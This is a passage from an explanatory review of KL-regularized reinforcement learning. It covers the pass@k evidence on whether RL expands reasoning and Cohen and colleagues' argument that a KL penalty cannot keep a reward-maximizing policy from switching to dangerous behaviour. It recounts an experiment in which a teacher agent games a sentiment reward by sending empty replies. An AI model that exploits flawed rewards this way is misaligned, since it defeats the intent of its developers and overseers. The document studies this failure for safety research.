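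If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantage can't exceed 1. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reference's total probability of all correct responses, because any single long text is extremely improbable. At $\beta=0.1$, correct responses can reach a total probability of one half only if the reference produces one at least once in about 22,000 attempts. At $\beta=0.01$, once in $10^{43}$ attempts is enough. The weak KL penalties common in mathematics training are therefore almost never what keeps correct answers rare.

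### Zero and nearly zero

If the reference gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward is high enough to make the tuned model produce it. Language models seldom assign zero probability, because their logits are finite. Wu and colleagues point out that every finite text the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability.

Zero probabilities do arise when developers block certain tokens or drop unlikely ones during sampling. The main tests of reasoning models described below use a temperature of 0.6 and a "top-p" setting of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If only two tokens are plausible, these settings never sample the less likely one once the model gives the other more than about 85%. For example, if training raises one token from 80% to 90%, the other stops appearing in the test, although the model still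 gives it a probability of 10%.

When the reference gives a correct answer a tiny probability, sampling is unlikely to find it. An answer with a probability of one in a million has a 0.8% chance of appearing in 8,192 samples. Algorithms such as GRPO compare the rewards of the responses sampled for a problem, so they learn nothing from that problem if every response is wrong.

Failing to find an answer doesn't show that its probability is zero. After 8,192 failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about one in 2,700.

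### Reasoning beyond the base model

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. The tilting formula seems to support them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-regularized training as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. But a base model gives every solution some probability, so the claim is informative only if it concerns solutions the base model could produce in a realistic number of samples.

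Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, but when $k$ is large it measures how many problems a model can solve at all within $k$ attempts.

One study compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of samples grew, in mathematics usually at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. In a controlled training run, accuracy on the training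 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such grade-school word problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. The same pattern appeared in the programming tests, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible.

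They conclude that current training methods reuse reasoning already present in the base model. They also found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, but they tested only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's solutions stayed well above the base model throughout the pass@k curve.

### Why the penalty does not explain the losses

Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their controlled runs, and pass@256 fell anyway. When they added a penalty of strength 0.001, accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

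Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum, which tilts a fixed reference by a right-or-wrong reward, never has lower expected pass@k than the reference for any $k$. The tilted policy is more likely than the reference to solve each problem, so it does better over any number of independent attempts. If pass@k really falls, either the trained policy is not the tilted one or the sampling settings have removed some of its answers.

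With a penalty as weak as 0.001, training could plausibly end far from the optimum, and practice on one problem could make solutions to another rarer. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

### ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL researchers argue that base models catch up only in specialized domains where they were already well trained. The method starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trains it with a version of GRPO designed to sustain exploration. It includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference,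 which reduces the penalty for departing from the original model.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, compared the trained model with its base. The table gives the percentage solved for five kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked tasks.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Larger number of attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
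| Graph colouring, hard set | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

The base model could already colour graphs with 20 vertices, but so rarely that the ability looks new when judged by single attempts. It solved 41% of these puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 76% within 2,048, so it could solve a typical one about once in every one or two thousand attempts. Boxnet is better evidence of expansion, since ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. The last two rows show losses that would not be visible from single attempts.

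Across the mathematics, science, factual and programming benchmarks, ProRL solved 36 questions that the base model had failed, but failed 163 that the base model had solved. A later version gained 48 and lost 175. Losses also exceeded gains in all six other model comparisons.

These counts overstate the losses relative to the gains, because the base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving only 841 that could be gained. ProRL lost 6.4% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 4.3% of the rest. The later version lost 6.8% and gained 5.7%. Chance also causes some losses and gains, since a model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192 attempts. But if both models had the same success rates, chance would produce as many gains as losses on average.

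Guessing matters more with this many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. The base model's final answers were also more varied, which gives it more chances to guess correctly.

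Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare mistakes by the answer checker can affect such results. They cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who count an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and who find stronger evidence that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. But guessing cannot explain everything. On one version of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21.

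Answer formats raise the opposite concern. The base model often wrote correct answers in a form the Reasoning Gym checker did not accept, whereas ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym tasks and generally used the right form. ProRL could therefore score higher because of better formatting rather than better reasoning. To address this, Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats, so their scores are not directly comparable with those originally reported for ProRL.

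### Amplification and new abilities

The experiments differ in whether the base model appears in the training objective at all.

| Training | KL penalty | Coverage with many attempts, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled runs by Yue and colleagues | None | Falls as training continues |
| Their GRPO run with a penalty | 0.001 | Much lower pass@128 than without the penalty |
| DAPO run by Wu and colleagues | None in the standard recipe | Lower on four of six benchmarks, higher on two |
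| ProRL | Yes, with reference resets | Lower overall, higher on some puzzles |

The rule from control theory works only through the KL penalty. In runs without the penalty, only the starting weights and the sampled responses can keep the policy close to the base model.

A comparison of two training methods supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, once with DAPO and once by supervised fine-tuning on provided solutions. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Training on provided solutions can teach a model methods it would almost never have sampled itself.

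Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities also depends on what counts as new. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole puzzle about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the puzzle 60% of the time, about 600 times as often, even though each step is less than twice as reliable. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL's gains may come from combining partly reliable skills in this way, but they have not tested the idea.

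The example also shows why the order of training problems could matter. At the same reliability per step, a model solves a three-step puzzle in one attempt out of eight, so it can practise the steps there before it faces the ten-step version. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can extend reasoning beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues don't rule this out, since they limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger-scale training and interaction over many turns might change it.

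### When bad behaviour is cheap

The KL formula also applies to behaviour that developers want to prevent. If a trusted person would never do something, a reference that matched that person exactly would give it zero probability, and any policy that sometimes did it would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. If the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, a policy can do it every time with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

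Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to predict trusted people will make this kind of error in unfamiliar situations. They assume the reward is imperfect, so policies that earn close to the maximum reward are likely to be dangerous. Developers therefore rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to what trusted people would do.

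The first difficulty is that predictive training and safety constrain opposite directions of the KL divergence. Let $\tau$ be the trusted people's policy and $\pi$ the trained policy. Predictive training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small, but safety requires a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, the reference takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the trained policy copies the reference. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is only about 0.01 nats and the trained policy incurs no KL penalty, yet $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite.

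Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor. This predictor averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, giving more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express.

1. Take any hypothesis about the trusted people and an event that has never happened. Another hypothesis agrees with the first until the event occurs, then predicts that the people will switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
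2. The second hypothesis needs only $b$ more bits of program. These describe the reward function, the event, a number used in searching for the policy, and a small fixed amount of code. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-b}$ times that of the first.
3. The event has never happened, so both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, and the data cannot reduce this ratio.
4. The predictor therefore gives the switch at least about a $2^{-b}$ share of its probability, and a policy that makes the switch diverges from the predictor by at most about $b\log 2$ nats.

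The bound covers the total divergence from everything the policy does afterwards, however long it acts. For example, with $b=100$ the bound is 69 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for that divergence is 6.9 units of reward, so a policy that gains 0.1 per step by switching makes up for the penalty after 69 steps.

More data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before, which leaves fewer of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still has not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

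They do not recommend replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the difference in probabilities directly. With a limit on that distance, only actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfect. A KL limit at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the reference assigns zero probability.

### A silent teacher

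To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. The researchers capped the divergence at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation instead of penalizing it.

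With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the short exchanges left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the reference predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behaviour but could not sustain it as consistently.

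GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the limit, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as common or became more common. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

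Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the silent policy is further from real teachers than from the model that predicts them. They did not measure this in the training data, so it is a guess.

The experiment shows that an agent can, with little KL divergence from the reference, push a language model into a simple pattern and exploit it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple. The conversation also contained no unprecedented event of the kind the theorem requires. The theorem describes a predictor that nobody can build. It proves that a dangerous policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it, and the number of extra bits could be large in practice.

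### A reference that rules out more

Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" reference that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the most credible hypotheses, instead of averaging over hypotheses. If the trusted people would never take an action under one of these hypotheses, the reference gives it zero probability, and no reward can make the policy take it.

If the set of credible hypotheses is large enough, then with high probability it includes the true description of the trusted people. When it does, the pessimistic reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so any limit on divergence from this reference is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted people.

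The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person for help, which it does less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so the proposal has no experimental support. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of credible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

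### References that are too certain

A reference can also allow too narrow a range of actions in unfamiliar states. In robot control, researchers often fit a neural network to a few expert demonstrations to predict an average action and a spread for each state. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* reports that the spread collapses toward zero away from the demonstrations, where the network has the least data to support a narrow prediction. The fitting procedure checks predictions only in the demonstrated states, so it does not prevent the collapse.

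A smaller spread raises the KL penalty for any change to the average action. The penalty therefore pulls the policy hardest toward the reference in states where the reference's actions may be poor.

The proposed remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The researchers tested it on opening a door with a simulated robotic hand. They gave every reference the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and varied only the spread. The trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time with spreads from neural networks, including ensembles, and nearly every time with the spread from the Gaussian process. The neural networks' spreads had a minimum value in these tests, so the spread had to grow in unfamiliar states as well as stay above zero.

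The method takes more computing time. On a simulated running task with 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. It also needs a measure of distance between states, which is easier to define for a robot's joint positions than for text.

The two remedies change the reference in opposite directions. The Gaussian process lowers the KL penalty on unfamiliar actions so that the agent can explore, while the pessimistic reference raises the penalty or forbids those actions. They differ because the two groups trust the reward to different degrees. In the door task, the reward depends on whether the door opened, so a policy that finds a new way to earn it has usually done what the researchers wanted. Cohen and colleagues assume that an unfamiliar way of earning a high reward is more likely to exploit a mistake in the reward.
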